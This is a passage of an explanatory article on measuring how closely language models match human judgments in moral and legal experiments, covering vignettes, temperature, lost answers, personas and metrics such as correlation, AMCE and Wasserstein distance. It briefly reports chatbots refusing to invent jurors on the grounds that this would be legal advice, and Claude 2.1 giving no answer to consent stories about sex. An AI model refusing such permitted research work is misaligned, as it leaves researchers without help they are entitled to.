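# Measuring how well language models match human judgments in specific normative domains

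## What does it mean for a model to match human judgment in a narrow domain?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer almost any question about right and wrong, including who caused an accident, whether a visitor broke a rule, and whether a patient validly agreed to an operation. Psychologists and legal scholars have long asked people such questions in controlled experiments. In the early 2020s, researchers began asking models the same questions and comparing their answers with people's.

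In one of the best-known experiments, published in 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave participants a story about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment, wants to make as much profit as he can, and wants the program to start. It starts, and it harms the environment. Knobe asked participants whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. He gave other participants the same story with "help" in place of "harm". The chairman is equally indifferent in both versions, yet 82% of those who read about harm said he acted intentionally, compared with 23% of those who read about help.

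Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, collected 100 responses to this experiment from each of four leading models of the time. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro called the harm intentional in every run of the harm version and never called the help intentional in the help version. Llama 2 showed a weaker form of the same asymmetry.

Whether the models match people here depends on whether we compare the direction of the effect or the distribution of answers. Changing "harm" to "help" shifted people's and models' answers in the same direction. But nearly a fifth of Knobe's participants did not call the harm intentional and almost a quarter called the help intentional, while three of the four models never gave either minority answer.

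### The parts of a comparison

A *normative domain* is a kind of judgment that applies a standard, such as judgments about who caused a harm, whether someone violated a rule or whether consent was valid. Judgments of intention are a borderline case. Knobe's result drew attention because it showed that moral considerations influence these judgments, which seem only to describe what the chairman intended.

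The story and its question together form a *vignette*, a short text that experimenters vary in controlled ways. Each version is a *condition*. The chairman experiment has two conditions, but others have many more because they test every combination of several factors. Almeida and colleagues also reran a study of causation that varied whether a character broke a norm, how two people's actions combined to produce the outcome, and which of four stories the participant read, which makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 conditions. The *condition mean* is the average answer in one condition, taken over people or over repeated runs of one model. For a yes/no question, it is the percentage of yes answers, so Knobe's condition means are 82% and 23%.

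A more recent test of the same effect shows the arithmetic. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, used 80 short scenarios, half with a bad side effect and half with a good one, and asked models to rate from 0 to 10 how intentionally the character had caused it. They averaged the ratings within each half and subtracted:

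Δ = μ(bad side effects) − μ(good side effects)

A positive Δ means that the model rates bad side effects as more intentional than good ones. Llama, Mistral and Gemma all showed a clear positive difference after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but barely showed one before it. Raimondi and colleagues collected 283 ratings per scenario from each model to match the 283 participants in the human study they used for comparison. They warn that the runs do not represent 283 separate individuals, since each is a sample from the range of answers that one model can give.

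The human answers a model is compared with are the *human baseline*, and they always come from a particular group. For the chairman story, Almeida and colleagues used a 2021 replication rather than Knobe's original sample. For an experiment on rules, their baseline was 127 students in an introductory law course at an Irish university. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a study of causal and moral judgment, used 25 yes/no answers per story from crowd workers. A story that splits the wider population evenly can easily come out at 40% or 60% with only 25 answers, so some disagreement between a model and such a baseline is bound to be noise.

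A human baseline also depends on the experimental design used to collect it. In a *between-subjects* experiment, each participant sees one condition; in a *within-subjects* experiment, the same participant sees several. This choice can change the judgments people give. Suppose two friends drive home equally drunk, and one hits a pedestrian while the other gets home without incident. People who hear about only one of the drivers tend to judge the unlucky one more harshly, partly because the accident seems more likely in hindsight. Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) measured effects of this sort. Negligence ratings differed when separate groups read about the bad and the neutral outcome, but when the same people saw both outcomes, the differences became small for everything except blame and punishment.

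To run a between-subjects design on a model, the experimenter starts a fresh conversation for every condition. For a within-subjects design, the experimenter must keep the earlier questions and answers in the prompt. Almeida and colleagues did this, clearing the history before each new simulated participant. If an experimenter showed a model both drivers and compared its ratings with those of people who saw only one, the comparison would be between answers to two different tasks.

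### Agreement, correctness and reasoning

A claim such as "GPT-4 judges intentional action the way people do" can mean that the model gives the same answers as people, that its answers are correct, or that it reasons the way people do. These experiments directly measure only whether the model's answers match people's.

Measuring whether a model is correct about the chairman case would require an answer key, and nobody has one. Many philosophers and psychologists regard the asymmetry in people's judgments as a bias, in which moral disapproval distorts a factual judgment about what the chairman meant to do. Knobe has argued that it is not a bias. If it is a bias, a model that reproduced the human percentages exactly would score perfectly on agreement and share the mistake. Nie and colleagues compute their main score the same way as accuracy but call it "agreement", because they do not want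 to imply that a higher number is necessarily better. Whether ordinary people are the right standard is a separate dispute.

The claim about reasoning is harder to test, because two systems can produce the same answers by different routes. A model might weigh the chairman's indifference against the damage he foresaw, or it might reproduce the published result of a famous experiment, and the percentages would look alike. Almeida and colleagues take no position on whether models reason about moral and legal questions as people do. They use the word "intuitions" for convenience and allow that it may refer to something quite different in a machine. They also think that asking a model for its reasons is not enough, because models make things up and have no special access to their own workings.

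Matching human judgment can also mean matching more than the verdict. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave five models a story about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Most of the models, like people, rated the physician's character higher when he reported the fraud. But reporting it barely changed people's ratings of how much he wanted to help others (−0.01 on a six-point scale), while it raised every model's ratings of that motive by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. A researcher who collected only the character ratings would have missed this disagreement. The motive ratings are still only answers to questions, however, and Wu and Dreher make no claim about the mechanism that produced either set of ratings.

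Raimondi and colleagues took a fine-tuned model and replaced its internal activity at a single critical layer with that of the version from before fine-tuning. The chairman-type asymmetry disappeared. This is good evidence about where in the network the effect depends on fine-tuning, but it helps little in comparing the model with people, because the human experiments include no comparable intervention.

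### Narrow tests and broad ones

Early work addressed morality broadly. The ETHICS dataset (2020) tested whether models could predict human moral judgments across several ethical frameworks, and Delphi (2021) learned from 1.75 million such judgments, most of them from educated crowd workers in the United States. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note that the predictions on ETHICS were brittle, and that Delphi drew criticism because its makers presented it as a future source of moral judgment rather than as a representation of the views in its data.

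Large collections of stories by crowd workers also lack experimental control, as Nie and colleagues point out. When a model's answer differs from people's, it is hard to tell which feature of the story accounts for the difference. Nie and colleagues therefore took their 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers whose experiments varied one or a few features at a time. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is sitting on it, Billy climbs on although he isn't allowed to, and the horse breaks under their combined weight. People tend to answer that Billy caused it to break. If Billy is given permission and the rest of the story stays the same, any shift in the answers must come from the rule he no longer breaks.

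How closely a model matched people also varied from one narrow test to another. Almeida and colleagues reran eight experiments and, for seven of them, calculated the correlation between a model's condition means and people's, which is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly together and near 0 when they are unrelated. For GPT-4, the correlation was 0.92 on rule violations and 0.58 on valid consent. Because of this kind of variation, their main methodological recommendation is that researchers stop making sweeping claims about how well a model is aligned in "moral and legal reasoning" and instead investigate separately how closely it approximates people when it identifies causes, decides whether someone violated a rule, or detects valid consent.

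The advice is sound, but the two correlations support it less firmly than they seem to. The consent experiment had only nine conditions, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.58 runs from −0.14 to 0.90 and overlaps with the interval for rules. The stronger evidence is that the models ordered the consent conditions differently from people. The eight experiments were also not a systematic sample of moral and legal judgment, since Almeida and colleagues chose them for their importance, the availability of data and their power to separate rival hypotheses. They show that agreement varies from one area to another, but they don't establish where the borders between areas lie.

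Researchers still debate broad questions, and since 2025 much of that debate has been about the difference between moral *performance*, producing acceptable answers, and moral *competence*, producing them for the right reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarizes the argument of Haas and colleagues, who warn of a "facsimile problem": a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object to scoring models on whether they predict the human verdict. They prefer to score five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, attaching reasons to them, reaching a coherent judgment, and noticing when information is missing. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly criticize tests that check mainly for a match with human judgments.

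*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) argues that cases from one area of morality provide no evidence about general competence, so a proper test needs cases that cover the range of plausible situations and include distracting detail. When the study added morally irrelevant detail to its cases, eight models listed a different number of relevant features, but the content of what they listed stayed much the same.

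This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a result about consent as a result about morality. It is not a reason to avoid measuring consent, because the two kinds of test measure different things. The noise test deliberately has no human baseline, so a model could pass it and still disagree with most people about whether Billy broke the horse.

The broad verdicts also depend a good deal on how the models are tested. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that recent reports overstate how poorly models perform, partly because open-ended questions don't elicit everything a model can offer. When frontier models instead wrote rubrics for analysing moral cases, as human experts had done, their rubrics covered 83–89% of the considerations in the experts' rubrics.

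### Who uses the measurements

The most ambitious use is to let models stand in for human participants. Dillion and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, based on a correlation of 0.95 between an earlier GPT model's moral ratings and people's. Simulated participants are cheap and available at any hour, but researchers who rely on them need to know whether they show effects that people don't, as well as whether they reproduce the effects that people do show. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a rerun of 156 published experiments in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had *not* been significant in people, depending on the model. The second figure is more worrying for anyone hoping to discover something new about human judgment,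 because it means that a significant effect among models is weak evidence of an effect among people.

A more modest version of this use keeps the human participants and debugs the questionnaire with models first. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) does this by examining the reasoning that simulated respondents write out, to see whether different demographic groups would understand a question as its designers intended. Real people answer the question afterwards, so a misleading simulation does less harm.

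Developers have another purpose: they want to know whether a system's judgments are acceptable before they let it advise people or act for them. Agreement with people is one piece of evidence, but how strong that evidence is remains contested. In a *Nature* paper that the University of Alabama at Birmingham describes on its website, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities argue that current tests do not prove moral competence, and that such proof should come before anyone relies on a model for tasks like allocating donor organs. Narrow comparisons still help developers diagnose specific problems. If a model treats consent as valid whenever someone says "yes", a test on consent can expose this, while an average over many moral topics may hide it.

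Lawyers also need to know what ordinary people think. Negligence law appeals to the conduct of a reasonable person, courts often read a statute according to the ordinary meaning of its words, and a trial lawyer has to guess how a jury will see the facts. A model that reliably predicted lay opinion would be a cheap substitute for a survey. But a lawyer needs to know how divided people are about the case at hand, and a model can fail to show this even if its answers shift in the right direction from one case to the next. Repeated runs of GPT-4 on the chairman case all gave the same answer, while nearly one in five people in Knobe's sample disagreed with it.

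## How is an experiment on people rerun on a language model?

GPT-4's unanimous answers about the chairman came from a procedure with several steps, and the experimenter could have chosen differently at most of them. Almeida and colleagues describe their choices for all eight experiments and all four models in enough detail to follow the procedure from start to finish.

### Choosing a study and its human answers

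The experimenter needs a study whose stories and questions are public in their exact wording, preferably along with every participant's answers. Published averages show how answers differed between conditions, but usually not how much participants disagreed. The drawback of using public materials is that the model may have been trained on them.

Reusing the original human answers costs nothing and lets the experimenter compare the model with a known finding, but any faults in the data remain. The experiment on rules had 32 versions of its stories, but Almeida and colleagues could compare only 31 because a survey error had lost the human answers to one. Nie and colleagues instead paid for new answers. This let them ask people the same kind of yes/no question about stories from 24 different papers, but it meant the model was no longer compared with the answers behind the original findings.

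### Asking the question

Most psychological experiments ask for a number on a scale, but chatbots tend to reply in paragraphs. To get numbers, Almeida and colleagues used the system message, an instruction that comes before the conversation and governs how the model responds. In it, they told the model that it was an artificial intelligence that responds to vignettes using psychological scales, and that it should give only the number, with no explanation.

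These instructions make the answers easy to read, but they also change the task. The model is told that it is an AI, unlike the original participants, and may answer differently than if it were asked for an ordinary person's view. Banning explanations also gives it less opportunity to work through a complicated story, because a language model can do part of its reasoning in the text it writes.

If the original participants answered in stages, the experimenter has to reproduce those stages. In one of the hindsight experiments, the model first estimated how likely an accident was. The experimenter then gave it a second prompt containing that estimate, what had actually happened, and six more questions on topics including probability, negligence and blame. People in the original study went through the same sequence, but they had to remember their first estimate, whereas the model was shown its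 own.

If the model can see earlier parts of the conversation, they can also reveal what the experiment is testing. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, warns that a model shown two versions of a story side by side may infer that the experimenter expects different verdicts and answer accordingly. People do this too, which is one reason psychologists often give each version to a separate group.

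### Drawing many answers

A language model gives every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word) a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

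Suppose a model choosing between "yes" and "no" outputs "yes" 90% of the time at a temperature of 1. With the same story, it will output "yes" about 86% of the time at 1.2 and almost 99% of the time at 0.5. The experimenter's choice of temperature therefore partly determines how much a model's answers vary, and can also shift their average. People have no equivalent setting, so no temperature is obviously correct for comparing a model with them.

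Almeida and colleagues set GPT-4's temperature to 1.2, on a scale from 0 to 2, because its answers had varied very little at the default of 1. They set Gemini Pro's to 0.95 and the other two models' to 0.85, on scales from 0 to 1. They chose these values after a small number of trials, and they acknowledge that the same temperature doesn't seem to mean the same thing in different models. Some of the differences they found between models could therefore come from the settings. But temperature can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4 still gave no minority answers about the chairman's intention at 1.2, which suggests that its probabilities were extremely lopsided before the temperature adjustment.

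They usually collected 100 runs per model and study. They doubled this for the consent experiment because splitting 100 runs across nine conditions would have left only about eleven in each. The causation experiment had sixteen conditions but stayed at 100 runs, or roughly six per condition. Six runs give only a rough estimate of a condition's mean and a less reliable estimate of its spread, and more runs would have been cheap.

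### Answers that go missing

GPT-4 and Gemini Pro nearly always replied with only numbers, as requested, but Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 often added text, so Almeida and colleagues wrote pattern-matching code to extract the answers. On questions with a scale from 1 to 7, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro sometimes gave numbers between 10 and 70, which the researchers divided by ten. This is a reasonable guess, but the same questionnaire also contained scales from 0 to 100. If an answer of 50 was on that longer scale, it was the midpoint, which corresponds to 4 on the shorter scale, not the 5 that dividing by ten gives.

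When no rule could recover an answer, the researchers discarded it. The losses were very uneven. These are the shares of answers that survived in six of the eight experiments:

| Experiment | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 100% | 67% | 27% | 0% |
| Moral values questionnaire | 100% | 47% | 25% | 23% |
| Rule violation | 100% | 92% | 63% | 94% |
| Hindsight, separate groups | 99% | 28% | 77% | 54% |
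| Hindsight, both outcomes shown | 99% | 27% | 86% | 90% |
| Consent | 99.5% | 61% | dropped | 72.5% |

In the deception study, 73% of Claude 2.1's answers and all of Llama 2's were long-form text instead of a choice between "forbidden", "permissible" and "obligatory". The researchers left both models out of that comparison. In the first hindsight experiment, only 28 of Gemini Pro's 100 runs were usable.

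Unusable answers can bias the results, because a model may produce them more often when it would otherwise have given a particular verdict. Suppose a model leans towards "yes" in 60 of 100 runs and "no" in the other 40. If half of the "no" runs produce an essay instead of a verdict, the experimenter has 60 yeses out of 80 usable answers and reports 75% instead of 60%. More runs would make up for the precision lost when answers are missing at random, but they would not correct this bias. If the model writes essays mainly when it doesn't clearly favour either verdict, the usable answers will also overstate its confidence.

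Losses can also differ between conditions, which is worse because the experiment compares conditions. In the chairman study, Claude 2.1 failed to give a usable rating of blame or praise 12 times, always in the version where the chairman harms the environment. In the consent study, it gave no valid answer to any story about sex, so an average over its remaining answers would have covered only medical treatment and police searches. Almeida and colleagues therefore dropped the model from that analysis. Reports of reruns on models should give the losses for each condition, as researchers who study people do when participants drop out of one group more often than the other.

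### Reading the probabilities directly

An experimenter can avoid sampling altogether by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no". Nie and colleagues did this for models that simply continue a text, normalizing the two values so that they add up to 1:

P(yes | story) = p(yes) / [p(yes) + p(no)]

A normalized probability of 0.7 for "yes" can then be compared with the 70% of people who said yes. This method has no sampling error or missing answers, and it doesn't need pattern-matching to extract an answer from text. But normalizing can hide a refusal. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 3%, "no" 1%, and openings such as "I can't" the remaining 96%, the formula returns 75% yes.

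Users of many chat models also can't see these probabilities. Almeida and colleagues could not obtain them from any of their four models, and Nie and colleagues had to ask chat models for a verdict in words. Nie and colleagues warn against comparing results from the two methods, because a rise in agreement from an older text-continuing model to a newer chat model might come from the change of method.

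### Fresh sessions and invented people

Arbel, a law professor, reran three legal experiments on 2025 models using what he calls "silicon randomized controlled trials". A program contacts the model directly instead of through the chat website, so each session starts with no memory of the others. The program randomly assigns each session one version of a story, and Arbel then checks whether the model's answers shift between versions in the same direction as people's. He runs each experiment once with a *persona prompt*, an instruction to answer as a described person, and once without.

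Fresh sessions prevent a model from adjusting one answer to fit another, although Almeida and colleagues had already cleared the history between simulated participants. Random assignment matters less for a model than for people. In a human experiment, it balances the groups so that one doesn't end up with all the lenient participants. When the same model receives identical prompts, there are no such differences to balance, so randomization matters only once the personas differ.

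A rerun can also differ in design from the original study. In the original negligence experiment, each participant judged four stories in a row. Arbel gave each persona all four stories, but in separate sessions, so the model had no access to the earlier stories when it judged the next one. This removes any influence of one answer on another, including influences that were present in the human data.

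One of Arbel's personas is Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old married Hispanic homeowner. She is a Protestant with a high school education and an IQ of 102, and she leans Democrat. The prompt also describes her temperament and tells the model to answer from her perspective rather than its own. This can work because a language model predicts text from its context. People like Mary write differently, on average, from chatbots, and the description makes the model more likely to produce text like theirs, or at least like what others write about them. Arbel warns that such prompts can reproduce stereotypes.

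The negligence stories varied how common a precaution was and how much it cost. Adding personas to the sessions brought the models' sensitivity to cost closer to people's, cutting the average error from 5.64 to 3.30 points on a 21-point scale. It also moved their sensitivity to common practice slightly further from people's, raising the error from 3.52 to 4.72 points. Arbel concedes that the personas may only add random noise. If so, the models' answers don't reflect anything about Mary's views, and another source of variation might have worked as well.

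Nie and colleagues tried 25 personas on two older models and found that averaging over the personas did not raise the share of stories on which the models and people agreed. On moral questions, agreement ranged from 18.5% of the stories with the worst persona to 37.1% with the best. An experimenter who tries many personas and reports the best has used the human answers to choose the prompt, and would need new stories to test whether the persona works.

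The most demanding test gives the model the profiles of real participants. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, asked hundreds of people to rate how incriminating four pieces of evidence were, on a scale from 0 to 10, and then prompted three models with each person's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education. The average error was 2.52 points for GPT-4.1, 2.93 for Gemini 2.5 and 3.36 for Claude Sonnet 4. The participants differed from their group's average by 2.03 points, so someone who knew that average and predicted it for everybody would have done better than any of the models.

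### Why a hundred runs are not a hundred people

Raimondi and colleagues warn that their 283 ratings per scenario all come from one model, and the same warning applies to every rerun. With more runs, we can estimate more precisely how likely that model is to give each answer, but we can't learn how another model would answer, let alone a person.

The point has a simple statistical form. Suppose we question k models n times each and want to know how models of this kind answer in general. If σ²ₘ is the variance between models and σ²ᵣ the variance between runs of the same model, the variance of our overall average is:

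σ²ₘ / k + σ²ᵣ / (k × n)

Increasing n shrinks only the second term. With one model, k is 1 and the first term stays at its full size after a million runs. (Even this is generous, since it treats the models as independent draws, and developers train them on much of the same text.)

This affects how to read significance tests. Arbel collected nearly 10,000 simulated decisions from eight models, and tests that count each decision separately produce very small p-values. But when he tested whether models respond to a hidden contract fee more like laypeople than like lawyers, five of the eight did. Counting each model once, the p-value was 0.36, which is about the chance of getting at least five heads in eight tosses of a fair coin.

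Personas add variation between sessions, but that variation reflects how the model portrays different people. Checking whether it resembles the real differences between people requires human data.

### Newer models and hidden instructions

A model may be following instructions besides the persona prompt. Developers can put their own system prompts and content filters between the researcher and the model. When Harrington and Stillwell first asked chatbots to invent jurors and rate a confession on their behalf, some refused on the grounds that this would be legal advice. Others supplied implausible jurors, including a 102-year-old who worked part-time as a marine biologist and part-time as a DJ, and Michael Scott, the Scranton paper-company manager who is the main character of the television comedy *The Office*.

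Harrington and Stillwell suspect hidden instructions and safety filters, which plausibly explain the refusals. The odd jurors may have a simpler explanation. The prompt asked for twenty distinct and diverse people at once, which could lead a model to make each one more unusual than the last. They later supplied real profiles, which removes that problem. They also trained an openly available model on their participants' answers and report large gains in accuracy. The trained model may predict jurors better, but using it is no longer a rerun in the ordinary sense, because it has learned from the human data it is compared with.

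Some developers let users turn off a model's content filters, but this doesn't always help. Almeida and colleagues disabled Gemini Pro's filter for harmful content, but eleven of their requests in the moral values study still returned an error about the content.

Other parts of the 2023 procedure work less well with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. An instruction not to explain may shorten the visible reply without stopping the working behind it. Almeida and colleagues' limit of 600 tokens per reply could cut such a model off before it reached a verdict. Some reasoning models also accept no temperature setting, so the experimenter has to accept the developer's choice of how much their answers vary. The probability of "yes" is also less informative, because the model has usually settled on a verdict in its working by the time it answers, and another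 run might settle on a different one.

Arbel tested DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, alongside GPT-5 Chat, which answers without a long chain of reasoning. Both greatly exaggerated the effect of common practice on negligence judgments. The two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of reasoning. To measure that effect, an experimenter would have to run one model on the same stories with its reasoning on and off.

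## Which numbers show how closely a model matches people?

After a rerun, the experimenter has two columns of condition means, one from people and one from the model. Researchers compare such columns with half a dozen measures. A model can match people in *level* (its answers are about as high as theirs), *pattern* (its answers rise and fall between conditions as theirs do) or *spread* (its answers within one condition vary as much as theirs). No single measure captures all three, so different measures can rank the same models in opposite orders.

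An invented example shows the problem. Suppose people read about a driver who runs a red light and rate his blame from 1 to 7. The story has four versions, and three imaginary models rate them too:

| | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of each version | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 1, 7, 7 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3.5 throughout |
| Mean absolute error | – | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average offset | – | +0.5 | +2 | 0 |
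| Correlation with people | – | 0.89 | 1 | undefined |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Model C has the smallest error, although it rates every version 3.5. That is the average of the human means, so it is never far from any of them. Model B reproduces every difference between the versions but rates each one two points too high. Model A gets the order roughly right but doubles the gap between the extremes.

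### Level

The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*:

agreement rate = (stories on which the model and people get the same label) / (all stories)

Nie and colleagues labelled a story "yes" if more than 60% of people answered yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" in between. They labelled the models' answers the same way. GPT-4's labels matched people's most often, on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones.

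An agreement rate means little without knowing what a trivial strategy would score. People's answers were ambiguous for 29 of the 62 moral stories, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have agreed with them on 46.8% of the stories, more than GPT-4 did. The cut-offs between labels are also crude. With 25 answers per story, 15 yeses make a story ambiguous and 16 make it a "yes", so one participant can change the label. A model that answers "yes" every time also gets full credit for a story even if only 64% of people answered "yes".

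The *mean absolute error* avoids cut-offs. If hₖ is the human mean in condition k, mₖ is the model's mean and there are K conditions, then:

mean absolute error = (1/K) Σ |mₖ − hₖ|

The mean absolute difference measures how many scale points separate the model from people in a typical condition. Averaging the differences with their signs gives the average offset, which shows whether the model's answers are too high or too low overall.

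It is useful to report both a model's mean error, which is the average size of its errors in either direction, and its offset, which is how far its ratings are too high or too low on average. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) asked four models to estimate how people in each of 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. GPT-5.4 had a mean error of 0.93 points and an offset of −0.64, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a mean error of 0.68 and an offset of −0.19. An offset is relatively easy to correct by subtracting it from the model's ratings. This removes all of the error if every rating is off by the same amount in the same direction, but none of it if the errors average to zero.

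Model C has a real counterpart in the 2023 results of Nie and colleagues. On the causal stories, the small model Alpaca-7B had the lowest mean absolute error of any model, 0.28 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. Nie and colleagues also calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of "yes" to a story that people answered "yes" than to one they answered "no". Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and Alpaca scored only 0.51. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored 0.67, although its mean absolute error was much larger, at 0.41. Alpaca's probabilities probably stayed near the middle, where they were never very wrong, while text-davinci-003 gave more extreme probabilities, which produced large errors when people were divided.

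### Pattern

The usual measure of pattern is the Pearson correlation over condition means. With h̄ and m̄ as the averages of the two columns:

r = Σ (hₖ − h̄)(mₖ − m̄) / √[Σ (hₖ − h̄)² × Σ (mₖ − m̄)²]

The correlation is 1 only if the model's means, plotted against people's means, lie on a rising straight line. It is undefined for Model C, whose answers never vary, because the formula divides zero by zero.

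Adding two points to all of a model's answers, or doubling them, leaves r unchanged, so a correlation can't show whether a model exaggerates the differences between conditions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes the same problem in comparisons across whole experiments. It reports two sets of studies in which models' effects correlated with human effects at roughly 0.85 and 0.5, but the models overestimated the size of the human effects in both sets.

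A simple remedy is to divide the standard deviation of the model's means by that of people's means. A ratio of 1 means that the model separates the conditions as widely as people do. Model A's ratio is about 2.7, so it exaggerates the differences between conditions. Eriksson and colleagues found the opposite when they compared societies. The four models' ratios averaged between 0.43 and 0.49, so the models made societies look far too similar. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given scenario, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33.

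However, Eriksson and colleagues found that within one society, the same models' ratings varied more across scenarios than people's did. A researcher who reports that a model "exaggerates" or "compresses" human differences therefore has to say which differences.

### How much each feature counts

Conditions usually differ in several features at once, and a correlation blends their effects. Suppose the four versions of the red-light story come from combining two features:

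| | Nobody hurt | Cyclist hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Not speeding | 2 | 4 |
| Speeding | 3 | 5 |

To find how much speeding affects people's ratings, we average the two ratings with speeding, average the two without it, and subtract: 4 − 3 = 1. The same calculation for the cyclist's injury gives 4.5 − 2.5 = 2. Model A's ratings, in the same order as before, are 1, 1, 7 and 7, so the injury adds 6 points and speeding adds nothing. The model's correlation of 0.89 doesn't show that speeding has no effect on its ratings.

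This difference is the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), a measure of *factor weight* that comes from research on how people choose between options with many attributes. For a feature j and answers Y:

AMCEⱼ = (average Y where j is present) − (average Y where j is absent)

Nie and colleagues used the AMCE to test, for example, whether harm seems more permissible when it would have happened anyway. They averaged the yes/no answers to stories with inevitable harm and subtracted the average for stories with avoidable harm. For models whose probabilities they could read, they used the probability of "yes" instead of the yes/no answer. An AMCE of 0.25 means that the feature raises the chance of a "yes" by 25 percentage points, roughly the effect an abnormal event had on people's answers in the causal stories.

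This interpretation depends on the other features being balanced. They are balanced in the red-light example, because every combination occurs once. Nie and colleagues took their stories from many separate papers, so stories with inevitable harm may differ from the rest in other ways, and the AMCE would include part of the effect of those differences. The AMCE is still a fair way to compare models with people, since both judged the same stories, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of inevitability alone.

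An AMCE can also be zero for a feature that matters a lot, if the feature raises the answers in half of the stories and lowers them equally in the other half. Psychologists call it an *interaction* when the effect of one feature depends on another. Models seem to have more trouble with interactions than with the effects of single features, called main effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replication studies in which GPT-4 reproduced 73–81% of published main effects but only 46–63% of interactions.

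### Is the effect the same size?

Researchers use the same idea to test whether a model responds to a change in the story as strongly as people do. They treat the type of respondent, human or model, as one more factor and look for an interaction between it and the condition. With two conditions, the interaction is:

(m₁ − m₂) − (h₁ − h₂)

In the chairman story, the difference between harm and help was 59 percentage points for people (82% against 23%) and 100 points for the three unanimous models. The interaction is therefore 41 points, and its sign shows that these models exaggerated the human effect. On average they were almost right, answering "intentional" 50% of the time, against 52.5% for people. A correlation would be useless with only two conditions, because any two points lie on a straight line. Almeida and colleagues skipped it for this experiment because there were so few conditions.

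They tested the interaction against the 2021 replication and found it statistically significant. It was also significant for the blame and praise ratings collected in the same runs, but mostly because of Claude 2.1. Without that model, the interaction's effect size (partial η², which runs from 0 to 1) fell from 0.33 to 0.035. Claude 2.1's blame and praise ratings changed less than people's when the story changed from harm to help, although its judgments of intention on the same story changed more than people's.

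A significant interaction shows that some respondents differ, so the researcher still has to check each model separately. A non-significant one doesn't show that a model matches people, because with too few runs even a large difference can fail to reach significance. The standard analysis of yes/no answers also uses the logarithm of the odds, which is infinite when answers are unanimous (0% or 100%). This is a likely reason why Almeida and colleagues report a χ² value of −3368 for this analysis, although χ² can't be negative. The paper's separate tests for each model avoid the problem, and the raw difference in percentage points is easier to read.

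For ratings on a scale, psychologists often express the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two means in units of standard deviation:

d = (mean₁ − mean₂) / s, where s = √[(s₁² + s₂²) / 2] for groups of equal size

This makes different scales comparable, but it is misleading when one respondent is a language model. A model's answers often vary little, and a small s produces a very large d. In the chairman rerun, the four models' values of d for blame and praise ranged from 1.58 to 11.06. The scale ran from 0 to 6, so the two means could differ by at most 6 points. A d of 11.06 is therefore possible only if the standard deviation is below about 0.55. By comparison, people's standard deviations were 1.32 for the harm version and 1.41 for the help version.

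Suppose people and a model both rate one version two points higher than the other, but the standard deviation is 1.4 for people's ratings and 0.3 for the model's. Then d is about 1.4 for people and 6.7 for the model, and a reader would conclude that the model reacted nearly five times as strongly. Dividing both differences by the *human* standard deviation removes this artefact, and the researcher can report the model's lack of variation separately.

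### Spread

A model's condition means can closely match people's even when the spread of answers differs greatly. In one of the experiments that Almeida and colleagues reran, participants judged whether deceiving someone was forbidden, permissible or obligatory in nine cases, including one about a doctor who considers misleading a dying woman about her son's death. GPT-4's condition means correlated at 0.96 with people's. But GPT-4 gave the same answer in every run for six of the nine cases, while between 10% and 40% of people didn't give the expected answer. With the answers coded as 0, 1 and 2, the average standard deviation within a case was 0.53 for people and 0.16 for GPT-4.

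On a yes/no question, the percentage of yeses already determines the spread. If p is the proportion who answer yes, the standard deviation is √[p(1 − p)], which for the chairman story gives 0.38 (harm) and 0.42 (help) among people and 0 for the three unanimous models. On longer scales, two groups can have the same mean and even the same standard deviation while their answers are distributed differently. The *Wasserstein distance* compares the whole distributions. For a scale whose points are one unit apart:

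W = Σₓ |Fₕ(x) − Fₘ(x)|

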